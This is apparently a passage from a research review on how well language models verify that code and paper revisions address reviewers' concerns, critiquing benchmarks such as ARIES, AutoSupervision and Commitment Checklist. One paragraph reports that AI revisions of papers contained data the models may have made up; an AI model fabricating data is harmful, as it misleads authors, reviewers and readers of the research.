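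But picking was also easier in several ways. Exactly one of the four options was right. The question specified what kind of change to look for and where, which the model had to work out when it wrote the code. Memory may have helped here too, since a model that had seen the finished file might recognise the real line. The researchers left out comments that asked only for a deletion, so the two percentages cover slightly different sets of comments.

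The writing score is too low because a revision counted as correct only if it matched the author's code exactly. The reviewer in the Python example had said that the author could instead take the version numbers from a settings file that updates automatically. A model that did this would have been marked wrong even though it followed the comment.

Earlier studies give some idea of how many good revisions exact match rejects. In *Exploring the Potential of ChatGPT in Automated Code Refinement*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023) examined 206 GPT-3.5 revisions that didn't match the code author's, all for comments that the author had fully followed. They judged 42 (20%) to be correct. Most of these differed only in layout or left out code that didn't need to change, but eight were reasonable improvements on the original.

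In *Exploring the Potential of Llama Models in Automated Code Refinement*, Caumartin, Qin and colleagues (2024) accepted higher shares of non-matching revisions, though in a smaller sample. They accepted 4 of 10 by GPT-3.5 and 14 of 29 by CodeLlama, a small open model. They had chosen tasks that the other model had got exactly right, so these tasks were probably easier than most.

If between 20% and 48% of Qwen2.5-72B's non-matching revisions were also acceptable, its writing score would rise from 48.7% to between 59% and 73%. This estimate is rough because the models and comments differ, but even 73% is well below 90.9%, so Qwen2.5-72B probably did pick the right change more often than it wrote an acceptable one.

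This need not conflict with the ARIES result. GPT-4 had to consider about 54 edits for each comment in ARIES, and for most comments none of them was right. Qwen2.5-72B had four options, one of which was always right, and was given the location of the change. A model can easily be good at the second task and poor at the first. The *CodeReviewQA* results also come from models available by March 2025, none with more than 72 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of how the best current models would do.

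Most of GPT-3.5's genuine failures came from missing information. Guo and colleagues found that 107 of the 164 wrong revisions required knowledge of the project that the comment didn't provide, such as the style used in another file. In 32 more, the comment didn't make clear which code to change. GitHub shows where each comment is attached, but the researchers hadn't given the model this location. When they added it, GPT-3.5 solved 24 of the 32. GPT-4 solved 22 of them from the original comments, so whether a comment is clear enough depends partly on the model.

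### Changes that do not answer the comment

Code review datasets usually treat an author's later change to the commented code as the response to the comment. This greatly reduces labelling, but it assumes that the change addresses the comment, which is what a matcher is supposed to determine.

Guo and colleagues checked 400 of these pairs by hand, half from an established dataset and half from a new one with stricter filters. In 57 of them, the change appeared unrelated to the comment. Caumartin and colleagues reused the labels and counted 115 pairs, or 29%, in which the change followed the comment only partly or not at all.

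Such pairs make models look worse at writing than they are, because a model that does what the reviewer asked gets no credit when the author did something else. In the same 400 pairs, GPT-3.5 exactly reproduced the author's revision for 28% of the comments that authors had fully followed, 5% of those they had partly followed, and 2% of those with no apparent link to the change.

Models trained on them may also learn the wrong thing. CodeReviewer, a small model trained on the established dataset, exactly reproduced 33% of the revisions when tested on other examples from that dataset, but only 16% on the new one. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, scored 19% on the established dataset and 23% on the new one. Guo and colleagues had expected the established test to favour CodeReviewer, because the test examples resemble its training data.

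*CodeReviewQA* avoids most of this noise because two researchers checked its examples by hand. They kept only 13% of the candidates, dropping mismatched pairs as well as comments that already contained the new code, asked only for formatting or made no sense without other comments. This cleaning makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also removes the ignored comments and wrong links that make matching hard in practice.

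### Judging whether a comment has been addressed

Models did well at a task closer to everyday code review. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) studied how often programmers act on comments from AI review tools. They had too many comments to read, so they used language models to judge whether the programmer had addressed each one. On 150 comments that people had also labelled, the models agreed with the people 91.5% of the time.

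GPT-4.1 first decided whether a comment contained a specific request, which ruled out praise and vague advice such as "Suggest to test thoroughly". OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, then read the code under review and all later changes to the same file. It classified whether the code's author had dealt with all, some or none of the requests, or whether there was too little information to tell. The 91.5% counts a comment as addressed if the author dealt with all or some of its requests, and everything else as not addressed.

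This task is much easier than the one in ARIES. The model considers one comment and one file, and doesn't have to identify which edit answers the comment or work out why the author made a change, so the task is closer to verification than to matching. True cases were also more common. The researchers sampled only comments on files that later changed, and the authors had addressed 71 of the 150 (47%), while only 1.7% of pairs in ARIES match.

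Authors had addressed 80% of the comments by people in this sample, but only 36% and 26% of those from the two kinds of AI tool. A crude rule that labeled every human comment as addressed and every AI comment as unaddressed would therefore be right 73% of the time. The models' 91.5% accuracy should be compared with that baseline, and the improvement is still substantial.

The 91.5% is probably a little too high, because Sun and colleagues used the same 150 comments to choose their models and to calculate the figure. They tried several models at each step, then combined the three best from each, so some of the winning pair's lead may be luck. The effect is probably small, since other models came close at both steps. With only 150 comments, sampling error could also move the figure by four or five points in either direction.

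Sun and colleagues also give an overall accuracy of 97% for their full set of 5,652 comments. For 3,691 of these, the file did not change after the comment, so they counted the cases as correct automatically, since an author can't have addressed a comment in a file without changing it. They estimated 91.3% accuracy for the other 1,961 from the labelled sample. The 97% is a reasonable estimate of how many final labels are right, but nearly two-thirds of the cases required no judgement from a model.

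If such a judge were right 91.5% of the time about both matching and non-matching pairs, its F1 at the ARIES base rate would be about 27, the same as GPT-4's. It would find far more of the true matches than GPT-4 did but raise many more false alarms. A judge that works well for one comment and one file could therefore still be poor at searching a long list of edits.

### Closed threads and changed lines

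A simpler way to check whether a comment was addressed is to look at GitHub's records. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 comments by three AI agents and found that programmers had marked the threads of about 71% as resolved. Sun and colleagues, who had models read the later code, found that programmers had addressed between 1% and 19% of comments, depending on which of four AI tools wrote them.

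Better tools may explain much of this difference, since the two studies cover different products and periods, but the measures also differ. A programmer may close a thread because the problem is gone, because the comment was wrong, or just to clear the page, and may also fix a problem without closing its thread. Cynthia and colleagues allowed for this in one part of their study by also counting replies such as "done" as a sign that a comment was useful.

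Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, argues that neither a closed review thread nor a changed line shows that a problem is fixed. In one example, a function that reads a quantity from text should reject zero and negative numbers, but a reviewer notices that it accepts −3. The table follows the code through four revisions and shows the results that three checks would give. The first check counts the problem as fixed once the lines the reviewer commented on have changed. The second runs only the reviewer's example, and the third also tries 0, which the function should reject, and 7, which it should accept.

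| What the author does | Really fixed? | Changed lines | Reviewer's example | Three inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformats the code | No | Fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| Rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero | No | Fixed | Fixed | Not fixed |
| Moves the check to another function, which rejects both | Yes | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Alters that function so that it accepts zero again | No | Fixed | Fixed | Not fixed |

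Alenezi built 441 revision histories from 12 types of defect in small Python programs. Six or seven hidden checks tested whether each problem was present after each revision. The changed-line rule, which counts a problem as fixed if the commented line changes, gave that result in 460 of the 631 cases where the problem was still present (72.9%). It also missed 41 real fixes because the author had added code around the commented line without changing it.

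Alenezi chose how many histories of each type to include, so the 72.9% doesn't measure how often GitHub's records are wrong. Nearly a third of the 631 cases were cosmetic edits, which the changed-line rule always misclassifies, and a set with fewer of them would probably give a lower figure. The study does show clearly that the rule fails because it doesn't check what the new code does.

Another rule checked for protective code, such as a new condition or error message, in the function the reviewer commented on. It was wrong in 37% of the cases where the problem was still present, and it accepted 93% of the partial fixes. These changes seem to address the comment, much as an edit about a larger synthetic dataset seems to address a request for realistic data.

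### Running the code

Executable checks did much better. With three checks, Alenezi's REVAL procedure wrongly counted the problem as fixed in about 11% of the cases where it was still present. The rate was 37% with only the reviewer's example, because every partial fix passed, and about 3% with five checks.

REVAL also records which parts of the program each check used, and repeats the check only if a later revision changes one of those parts. A simpler procedure that used the same three checks but stopped after the first success was wrong in 30% of cases, because it could not detect problems that came back. REVAL reached the same verdicts as a procedure that repeated every check after every revision, with 34% fewer runs.

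Two of the three checks came from the hidden set that also determined the right answer, which gave REVAL an advantage. Alenezi therefore ran a second experiment in which one AI agent used the comment and the original code to write three checks for each defect, without seeing any revision. A separate agent wrote the checks that determined the right answer. The rate of false fixes was 13%, but with only 12 types of defect, the confidence interval runs from 0% to 26%.

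This second experiment suggests a way around the weakness that ARIES found. The agent writes down what a correct change must do and the computer checks whether the change does it, so the agent doesn't have to pick the right edit from a list. A model that writes well but matches poorly could still be useful here.

Checks still depend on a correct reading of the comment. The hidden checks and the second agent's answer key disagreed in 92 of 1,284 assessments, mostly because the comments didn't specify details such as whether a function may alter a list that belongs to another part of the program. Many comments also ask for clearer names or a better design, which no check can test. Alenezi didn't test a language model as a judge, so the study doesn't show whether checks are more reliable than a model that reads the changes.

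*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model judge treated two review comments as raising the same concern, although they asked for different changes. A programmer had created a database field with a length limit. The human reviewer asked for a `TextField`, which would remove the limit, while Claude Code pointed out the same limit but suggested raising or documenting it. The code that an agent wrote in response to Claude Code's comment failed the researchers' test because the limit was still there.

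That test looked for the word `TextField` in the program, so it would presumably also reject other good ways to remove the limit. Tests can be too narrow in the same way as exact match, but they can also show that two comments agree despite different wording. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a human and OpenAI's Codex described the same crash so differently that a standard measure of shared wording gave them 7 out of 100, yet the agent's revision based on Codex's comment passed the test.

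### One model reviewing another's code

If models can judge code well, a second model should be able to improve a first model's work. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 116 programming problems of medium or high difficulty. One model drafted a program for each problem. A reviewer model then read the problem and the draft, and submitted the draft either unchanged or revised. The reviewer couldn't run the draft. Hidden tests determined whether the submitted program was correct.

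| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

Review helped when GPT-5.5 had written the program, whichever model reviewed it. It didn't help when Claude Opus 4.7 had written the program, and review by GPT-5.5 made the results worse. One reason is that only 10 of Claude's 116 drafts failed, which left little to fix. GPT-5.5 also broke 12% of Claude's working programs, compared with 7% of its own.

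GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its 33 failed drafts on a second reading. This doesn't establish that it checks programs better than it writes them, because a second attempt without the draft might also have solved some of those problems, and the experiment had no such condition. At least one of Claude's repairs was trivial. The draft failed only because it contained formatting marks that the testing software couldn't read, and Claude removed them.

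The design also makes it hard to separate a reviewer's misjudgements from its coding mistakes. The reviewer always had to submit a complete program, so it could break a working draft either by wrongly judging it faulty or by making a mistake while tidying it. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced Claude's correct method for finding a running median with one that failed. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to first decide whether the draft needs changing. Scoring that decision separately would show how often the reviewer can tell a working program from a broken one.

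## Whether current models can tell that a revised paper resolves a concern

A programmer can test code by running it, but someone has to read a revised paper to decide whether it meets a reviewer's objection, such as a request for a more realistic dataset. *AutoSupervision* (Li et al., July 2026) tested how well models do this, using 8,790 concerns that reviewers had raised about articles in *Nature Communications*. The journal publishes reviewers' reports and authors' replies, so the researchers could follow each concern to its outcome. The best verification score was 0.501 out of 1, but this score isn't an accuracy, and a judge that labels most concerns correctly could easily score as low.

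### What the models read and what they answer

Li and colleagues give a model the reviewers' comments, the authors' responses and the revised manuscript, which is divided into blocks with identifiers. They do not list the earlier manuscript among the inputs. Without an earlier version to compare, a model has to infer what changed from the authors' response and the reviewer's complaint.

For each concern, the model fills in a three-part form. The last column shows reasonable answers for the hospital paper if its authors had added the new experiment.

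| Part | What the model fills in | The comment about the synthetic dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Characterisation | The kind of comment, one of 20 types of issue, and what the comment is about | A critique; dataset or evaluation protocol; the data in the results section |
| Verification | How much the manuscript changed, whether the concern is resolved, partially resolved or unresolved, and the passages that support this verdict | Clear change; resolved; the authors' reply about the admission records |
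| Grounding | The blocks of the revised manuscript that deal with the concern | The paragraph reporting the new experiment |

Each part has its own score:

characterisation = (F1 for kind of comment + F1 for type of issue + scope score) ÷ 3

verification = (F1 for resolution + F1 for amount of change + F1 for supporting passages) ÷ 3

grounding = F1 for manuscript blocks

F1 is macro-averaged over the possible answers for labels and micro-averaged for passages and blocks. The scope score gives partial credit: 0.2 for choosing correctly between main text and supplement, 0.4 for the right section and 0.4 for the right object, such as a figure or a table. The overall score is the average of the three parts.

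| Model | Characterisation | Verification | Grounding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.69 | 0.501 | 0.719 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.754 | 0.455 | 0.702 | 0.637 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.70 | 0.475 | 0.711 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained for the task | 0.708 | 0.490 | 0.643 | 0.614 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.563 | 0.376 | 0.451 | 0.463 |

The characterisation scores for Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 can be calculated from their other figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.624 overall, just below GLM-5.2.

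Li and colleagues conclude that models understand what reviewers want but struggle to tell whether a revision provides it. All five models scored lowest on verification. But the three parts combine different kinds of measurement, and only characterisation gives partial credit, so the gap between 0.754 and 0.501 doesn't show how much harder verification is.

### Why 0.501 is not an accuracy

The answer key marks 8,265 of the concerns as resolved, 434 as partially resolved and 91 as unresolved. We'd expect this imbalance in a journal's published articles, since editors seldom accept a paper while a reviewer's main objections stand. A program that always answered "resolved" would be right about 94% of the time.

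Macro-F1 weights the three answers equally, however rare they are, so the 91 unresolved concerns count as much as the 8,265 resolved ones. The table compares that program with a hypothetical judge on 1,000 concerns, of which 940 are resolved, 50 partially resolved and 10 unresolved.

| | "Resolved" every time | Invented judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 940 | 880 |
| F1 for resolved | 0.97 | 0.94 |
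| F1 for partially resolved | 0 | 0.34 |
| F1 for unresolved | 0 | 0.25 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

The judge labels 88% of the concerns correctly but has a macro-F1 of only 0.51. Although it makes twice as many mistakes as the program, an editor would much prefer it because it flags 38 of the 60 concerns that still need work, while the program flags none. The editor would also have to deal with 90 false alarms.

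Resolution also makes up only a third of the verification score. A model that judged every concern correctly but cited the wrong passages would lose up to a third of the marks. We therefore can't infer from Claude Opus 4.8's score of 0.501 how often it correctly judges whether a concern is resolved.

### An answer key written by a model

Li and colleagues checked GPT-5.5's answer key by having Claude Opus 4.8 label 1,600 of the same concerns, from 100 papers.

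Claude and GPT-5.5 gave the same resolution label 84.8% of the time. With so many resolved concerns, they would often agree by chance, and their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.26, compared with 0.8 for the ARIES labellers. If the sample had the same share of resolved concerns as the full benchmark, a program that always answered "resolved" would have agreed with GPT-5.5 more often than Claude did.

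Claude seems to have been the stricter judge. A kappa of 0.26 with 84.8% agreement implies a chance agreement of about 79%, so Claude must have marked roughly one concern in six as less than fully resolved, compared with one in seventeen for GPT-5.5. A comparison between two models can't show whether Claude was also the better judge.

The annotators agreed well on which section a concern was about (a kappa of 0.80) and fairly well on which manuscript blocks dealt with it (an F1 of 0.71). They agreed much less on which passages support the verdict (an F1 of 0.44). Li and colleagues explain that this evidence can be spread over several neighbouring passages of the review record, including the authors' reply, later follow-up and the reviewer's confirmation. Two careful readers could easily stop at different points.

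This limits what the main scores can show. Claude's grounding score as a test-taker was 0.719, and its agreement with GPT-5.5 as an annotator was 0.710. These are nearly the same measurement, because in both cases the researchers compared Claude's choices with GPT-5.5's. Claude's 0.501 also measures its agreement with GPT-5.5, and some of the remaining half must be disagreement where neither model is clearly wrong.

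Writing the key gave GPT-5.5 no obvious advantage on verification, where it scored only 0.455. One likely reason is that the annotating run had more information. The key cites next-round reviews in which reviewers confirm that a point has been dealt with, which settles the question. Having written the key seems more likely to explain GPT-5.5's lead on characterisation, since sorting complaints into 20 types depends a good deal on the sorter's habits.

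The results cover only models, whereas ARIES also reports a human expert's score. If a few scientists labelled a few hundred concerns, mostly partially resolved and unresolved ones, their scores would show whether 0.501 is poor or close to the best anyone could get against this answer key.

### Taking information away

Li and colleagues also removed the authors' response, the manuscript or both from what GPT-5.5 read, but always kept the reviewer's concern.

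| What GPT-5.5 saw | Characterisation | Verification | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern only | 0.676 | 0.042 | 0 |
| Concern and response | 0.696 | 0.236 | 0 |
| Concern and manuscript | 0.719 | 0.394 | 0.633 |
| All three | 0.754 | 0.455 | 0.702 |

Removing the manuscript roughly halved the verification score, from 0.455 to 0.236. The drop would have been small if GPT-5.5 had relied only on the authors' claims that they had resolved the concern.

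But GPT-5.5's verification score of 0.042 when given only the concern suggests another explanation for part of the fall. Always answering "resolved" would give a macro-F1 of about 0.32 for resolution, which would contribute 0.11 to the verification score even if the other two parts were entirely wrong. GPT-5.5 presumably answered that it could see no change or that the concern remained open. Those answers are reasonable without a manuscript, but nearly all of them would be wrong according to the answer key. So the low scores partly reflect GPT-5.5's caution when it has nothing to check, and they exaggerate how much the manuscript helps it judge.

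Removing the authors' response lowered the scores much less, and some of that drop may be automatic, because the passages a model should cite include parts of the response. The response may therefore matter even less to GPT-5.5's verdicts than the scores suggest.

### Training and smaller steps

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, on 9,211 concerns from 500 papers outside the test. Training raised its verification score from 0.376 to 0.490, which put this small model ahead of GPT-5.5 and just behind Claude Opus 4.8.

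One explanation is that general-purpose models are capable of learning this task but have had too little practice at it. ARIES reports a similar gain, with training doubling the score of a much smaller matcher. The other explanation is that Qwen learned the conventions of this answer key, including how rarely it uses the label "unresolved", how many passages it tends to cite, and how it separates categories such as experimental adequacy and baseline coverage. It is hard to see how else a small model could outperform GPT-5.5, which wrote the key. Characterisation, which depends heavily on such conventions, improved even more than verification, rising from 0.563 to 0.708. Testing the trained model on human labels would separate the two explanations, because having learned GPT-5.5's habits would help little there.

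Li and colleagues also tried splitting the work into steps for GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The model first characterised each concern and wrote search phrases. A program without AI then ranked the manuscript's blocks by shared words, mentions of figures or tables, and section, and kept the top 12 and the blocks next to them. GPT-4o mini chose the relevant blocks from this shortlist and judged whether they resolved the concern, handling four concerns at a time.

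The small model's overall score rose from 0.266 to 0.403, and its grounding score from 0.085 to 0.336. Grounding accounts for about 60% of the total improvement, so the model's greatest difficulty was probably finding the right place in a long manuscript. This is consistent with the trouble models have with long lists of edits. The shortlist relied largely on shared wording, but it only had to include the right block among a dozen or more.

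The experiment changed several things at once, though. The stepwise version used 4.6 times as many tokens, and a program converted its answers to the required format. The original version had left out about 7% of the concerns and the stepwise version left out almost none, so part of the improvement came from answering concerns that had been skipped. Even with this help, GPT-4o mini still scored below the untrained Qwen model. GPT-5.5 and Claude can already find most of the right blocks, so a shortlist would probably help them less.

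### A checker between two revisions

A checker with a mediocre score might still be useful to someone revising a paper. Li and colleagues tested this on ten papers. GPT-5.5 revised each original submission in response to the human reviewers' concerns. A second model then checked the revision concern by concern, and GPT-5.5 revised the paper again using the checker's feedback. In the control condition, GPT-5.5 made its second revision with only the raw reviews and the authors' responses. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the second revisions from the two conditions on each concern, without knowing which was which.

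The second revision left most concerns where they were in every condition:

- With no checker, 66.5% stayed the same.
- With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the checker, 70.8% stayed the same and the other 29.2% improved.
- With GLM-5.2, 64.6% stayed the same.

GPT-5.5 therefore made a difference to about a third of the concerns with or without a checker, but the checkers seem to have affected whether it made them better or worse. Li and colleagues report that GLM-5.2's feedback led to the most improvements, while GPT-5.5 made substantially more concerns worse when it had no checker. That makes sense if checkers help mainly by identifying which concerns the first revision has already settled, so that GPT-5.5 leaves those passages alone.

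They take the result as evidence that checkers with better scores on their benchmark are more useful, but two checkers and ten papers are too few to establish that. The feedback also gave GPT-5.5 an organised list of concerns, which might have helped even if the verdicts on it were wrong. Giving GPT-5.5 the same list with the verdicts shuffled would show how much the checking contributed. The final judge was also a model, and its judgements of what counts as resolved differ noticeably from GPT-5.5's.

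Other work also finds that models gain little from a second attempt without new information. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) had three models revise research reports they had written. Their scores changed by between −0.5 and +2.4 points when they only reflected on their own work, but rose by between 8 and 15 points when they received feedback on their research process. With feedback, DeepSeek-V4-Flash met a net 135 more of the scoring criteria, compared with a net gain of one after reflection alone, when it lost nearly as many as it gained.

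All of these comparisons are between AI revisions. Luo and colleagues instead compared AI revisions with the final versions written by the papers' own authors, and the AI revisions won less than 10% of the time. The faults they list include changes that were too small and data that the models may have made up. A checker that only tests whether the text now addresses the concern would probably accept made-up data.

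### Concerns that the next review leaves out

One way to check whether a revision resolves a paper's concerns is to have an AI reviewer read the revised paper afresh and see which complaints it no longer makes. This is appealing because it doesn't require matching revisions to concerns. *LLM-REVal*, which simulated several rounds of AI review and revision, includes a human check of what happened to the complaints that disappeared.

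GPT-5 sorted the comments on each of the 22 original papers by whether they came up again in the reviews of the revision. The researchers linked each comment that didn't come up again to the corresponding paragraphs in both versions, and two annotators independently judged whether the revision had addressed it.

| What happened to the concern | Number |
|---|---|
| The revision addressed it | 81 |
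| The revision did not address it | 93 |
| Changing the text could not have addressed it | 56 |

The researchers exclude the last group, which asked for things like new baselines or figures, and report that 81 of the remaining 174 concerns (47%) had been addressed. The whole table matters to anyone who wants to treat a reviewer's silence as a sign of success. Of the 230 concerns that the reviewers had stopped raising, the revision had clearly resolved, or at least could have resolved, only 35%.

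Chance is an obvious explanation for the others. A reviewer, human or AI, mentions only some of a paper's weaknesses and will mention a somewhat different set on a second reading. An AI reviewer that has ten possible objections to the hospital paper and lists five each time could easily leave the synthetic dataset out of its second review even if the paper had not changed. Some of the 81 may also have disappeared by chance, even though the revisions addressed them. Reviewing the unchanged papers a second time would have shown how many concerns disappear without any revision. It would also help to know how many of the repeated concerns the revisions had addressed, but the annotators judged only the ones that had disappeared.

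The rise in the AI reviewers' scores after revision has a similar weakness. All three reviewers scored the human-written papers higher after revision, by 0.26 to 0.30 points on average. But the researchers had picked papers that all three had scored below 6, and some of those papers qualified because of an unluckily low score. Their scores would tend to rise on a second reading even without revision.

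Some concerns may also be impossible to resolve through revision, for example if an AI reviewer objects to a paper's topic. One group of papers scored low in all six rounds, and most of them studied the failures or risks of AI models. GPT-5.5 gave the group an average score of 5.00 at the start and 4.75 after five revisions. Human reviewers had been more favorable, and several of the papers had been accepted at ICLR.

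### Promises to reviewers

Authors often tell reviewers what they will change, which gives a checker something more definite to look for than a complaint does. Chen and Gurevych (2026), in *Commitment Checklist*, used language models to audit such promises at two conferences. One model read the authors' replies, copied out each promise and linked it to the reviewer's comment. A model then read the final paper and decided whether the authors had kept the promise.

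| | ICLR 2025 | EMNLP 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 7,192 | 1,050 |
| Promises | 84,739 | 4,320 |
| Promises per paper | 11.8 | 4.1 |
| Promises kept | 75.9% | 72.9% |

New experiments and comparisons made up 28% of the broken promises at ICLR, and discussions of limitations or similar matters another 16%. Authors also promise experiments more often than anything else, so these shares don't show that they are more likely to break promises about experiments than other promises.

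The count uses a broad definition of a promise. The prompt told the model to include statements such as "We have added" and "We push this to future work". ICLR authors can upload a new version during the discussion, so many of the "promises" probably describe changes they had already made, which would raise the share of kept promises. Statements that postpone something to future work fit the idea of a promise even less well, since authors can keep them by doing nothing.

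To check the verdicts, Chen and Gurevych sampled 600 promises and recruited paid annotators, all native English speakers, through the website Prolific. Several annotators labelled each of 200 promises so that the researchers could compare their answers. People who evaluated the annotators' answers accepted 73% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 74% and 78%, which the paper treats as their accuracy. It concludes that the models come close to human agreement and that automated auditing is feasible.

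That is too optimistic. If authors keep about 76% of their promises, a program that always answered "kept" would be about as accurate as these models. A checker that was wrong 24% of the time could report 24% of promises as broken even if authors had kept every one. If its only mistakes were crediting authors with changes they never made, the true share of broken promises would be about 48%. Narrowing this range would require separate error rates for kept and broken promises. The tested accuracies may not apply to the audit either, because the cost estimate lists a preview version of Gemini 3 as the model that checked the promises, which isn't one of the three models tested.

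The people who did the checking may have been part of the problem. Deciding whether a paper contains a promised ablation study (an experiment that removes one component of a system to see what it contributes) takes some training, not just fluent English.

The models also saw no earlier version of the paper, only the promise, the reviewer's comment and the final version. That is enough to check a promise to test a method on a named dataset. In one example, authors had promised to use a dataset called MovieCoref, and according to the check, the name appeared nowhere in the paper. But another example is a promise to make a sentence "more concise", which nobody can check without seeing the original sentence. Promises to delete a claim or move a section also can't be checked without the earlier version.

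Chen and Gurevych propose using these verdicts in a checklist for authors, not as grounds for conferences to punish them. The checklist quotes each promise from the author's own reply and gives the model's tentative verdict. The author then confirms the change and says where it is, explains why it wasn't made, or reports that the model was mistaken. They estimate that this would cost less than three cents per paper. At the error rates above, an ICLR author with 12 promises would have to correct about three wrong verdicts. This would be a nuisance but take only a few minutes, because authors know where they made their changes. An author could still hide a broken promise by giving a false answer, and catching that would require a much more reliable model.

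## When generating runs ahead of verifying, and when the reverse holds

Some researchers have found that language models produce good answers more reliably than they judge them, which would make the ARIES result unsurprising. Others have found that models judge answers better than they produce them, and use this to train models on their own best answers. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers often measured different things.

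### Models that wrote better than people but judged worse

*The Generative AI Paradox* (already mentioned for its comparison of models with people) states its hypothesis as a formula. For a task *t*, *g* is how well someone generates answers and *u* is how well they understand such answers:

if g(human, t) = g(model, t), then u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

Here ε is a reasonably large margin. If a person and a model write equally good answers, the person should understand such answers much better than the model does. The hypothesis compares models with people, so it could be true of a model that judges better than it writes, as long as people judge better still.

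In the selective test, one of the researchers' two tests of understanding, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered questions freely and also tried to pick the right answer from a list. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one model beat people at writing answers but lost to them at picking. Both models did so on 7 datasets. The human comparison is a little loose because the human-written answers came with the datasets, while crowd workers did the picking.

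When GPT-4 had to pick the right summary of a document, it was always right if the other summaries were far off topic, but right only 19% of the time if they were subtly wrong. People did well in both cases. The edits in a revised paper are more like the subtly wrong summaries, since they all concern the same research.

In the interrogative test, a model wrote a text and then answered questions about it. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years "sketching designs" for a house, and then answered that they had sketched only one design. People answered questions about the models' texts more accurately than the models did. The researchers didn't test people on their own texts, but assumed that people would almost always answer correctly.

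In the same study's image tests, the programs that generated images were less accurate than the programs that chose among them. The latter were also less accurate than people, so the researchers count this as support for their hypothesis. But different programs did the generating and the choosing, so the result can't show that any one model creates more than it understands.

These results date from 2023. The researchers expected weaker models to show the paradox more strongly, and GPT-3.5 often did show it more strongly than GPT-4. If they were right, the paradox may have weakened since.

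### Answers that fail a model's own check

In September 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but said "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) measured how often models contradict themselves like this. A model is consistent on a question if its check agrees with what it was asked to write.

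A model that approved everything would look perfectly consistent. To prevent this, the researchers asked the model for a deliberately wrong answer in some cases and had it choose between two texts in random order in others. Guessing therefore gives about 50% consistency.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Add or subtract numbers | 67.7% | 75.6% |
| Change one number in a calculation to reach a target | 66.0% | 62.0% |
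| Write in keeping with a given persona | 79.6% | 52.0% |
| Answer trivia questions | 89.6% | 95.3% |
| Rewrite a sentence in a given style | 92.6% | 94.3% |

These figures show that models often contradicted themselves, but not whether the answer or the check was wrong. In one of the study's examples, a model had to change one number in 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 so that the total became 52. It offered 4 × 7 + 3 × 11, which equals 61, and later judged that the total was not 52. In another, a model asked to write as a gun control advocate defended the right to bear arms, then correctly attributed the text to a Second Amendment advocate when checking it. Both cases count as inconsistent, although in each the model's check was right and only its answer was wrong.

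Li and colleagues then trained an open model, Alpaca-30B, only on answers and checks that agreed with each other. Its consistency rose from 60% to over 90%. Its answers and checks also became more accurate, although nobody had labelled which ones were right.

Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, use a stricter measure. They compare how readily a model would write each of many possible answers with how readily it would accept them:

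writing score = log(probability of the answer ÷ (1 − probability of the answer))

checking score = log(probability of "yes" ÷ probability of "no")

The writing score is the probability of the answer's first token. If a model is consistent, the two scores should rise and fall together across all the answers. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the correlation was 0.76 when the answers were categories, such as "insect" for a bee, and 0.58 when they were synonyms.

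The mismatches went both ways. Gemma answered yes when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but gave "mammal" a low probability as the next word after "A poodle is a kind of". It answered no when asked whether olives are fruit, although "fruit" was its most likely next word after "Olives are a kind of".

The poodle example may not be a mistake, since "dog" is a more natural way to finish the sentence. Possible continuations compete for probability, while a model can answer yes to any number of separate questions. Similarly, a model writing a revision may be unlikely to defend the synthetic dataset, because a new experiment is the more obvious response, but a good judge should still accept the defense.

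Training for consistency can also make a model worse at writing answers. Rodriguez and colleagues trained Gemma to rank answers in the same order when checking as when writing, which raised the correlation for synonyms from 0.58 to 0.77. But the trained model almost never ranked a correct synonym near the top of its own predictions. Its score for doing so fell from 17.9 to 0.02, where 100 would mean the correct words always came first. Its checks were about as accurate as before.

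### Asking for a second look

Evidence is mixed on whether models that judge their own work well can improve it on review, partly because self-correction requires more than judgement. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and producing a correct solution. A model that detects an error in its answer may still be unable to write a better one.

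The same study found that weaker models, such as GPT-3.5, corrected a larger share of their errors than a stronger DeepSeek model did, by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7. It suggests that strong models make fewer shallow errors, and that the errors they do make are harder to fix. If so, a model can have a low correction rate because its first drafts contain few easy errors, rather than because it is bad at judging them.

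*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) compared methods of self-correction on commonsense questions, mathematics and programming. The methods could raise accuracy, especially on complex reasoning, but added little for models that already reason at length before answering. Perhaps those models catch many of their mistakes as they reason. Some of the methods use outside help or extra training, so not all of the gains show that a model can find its own mistakes unaided.

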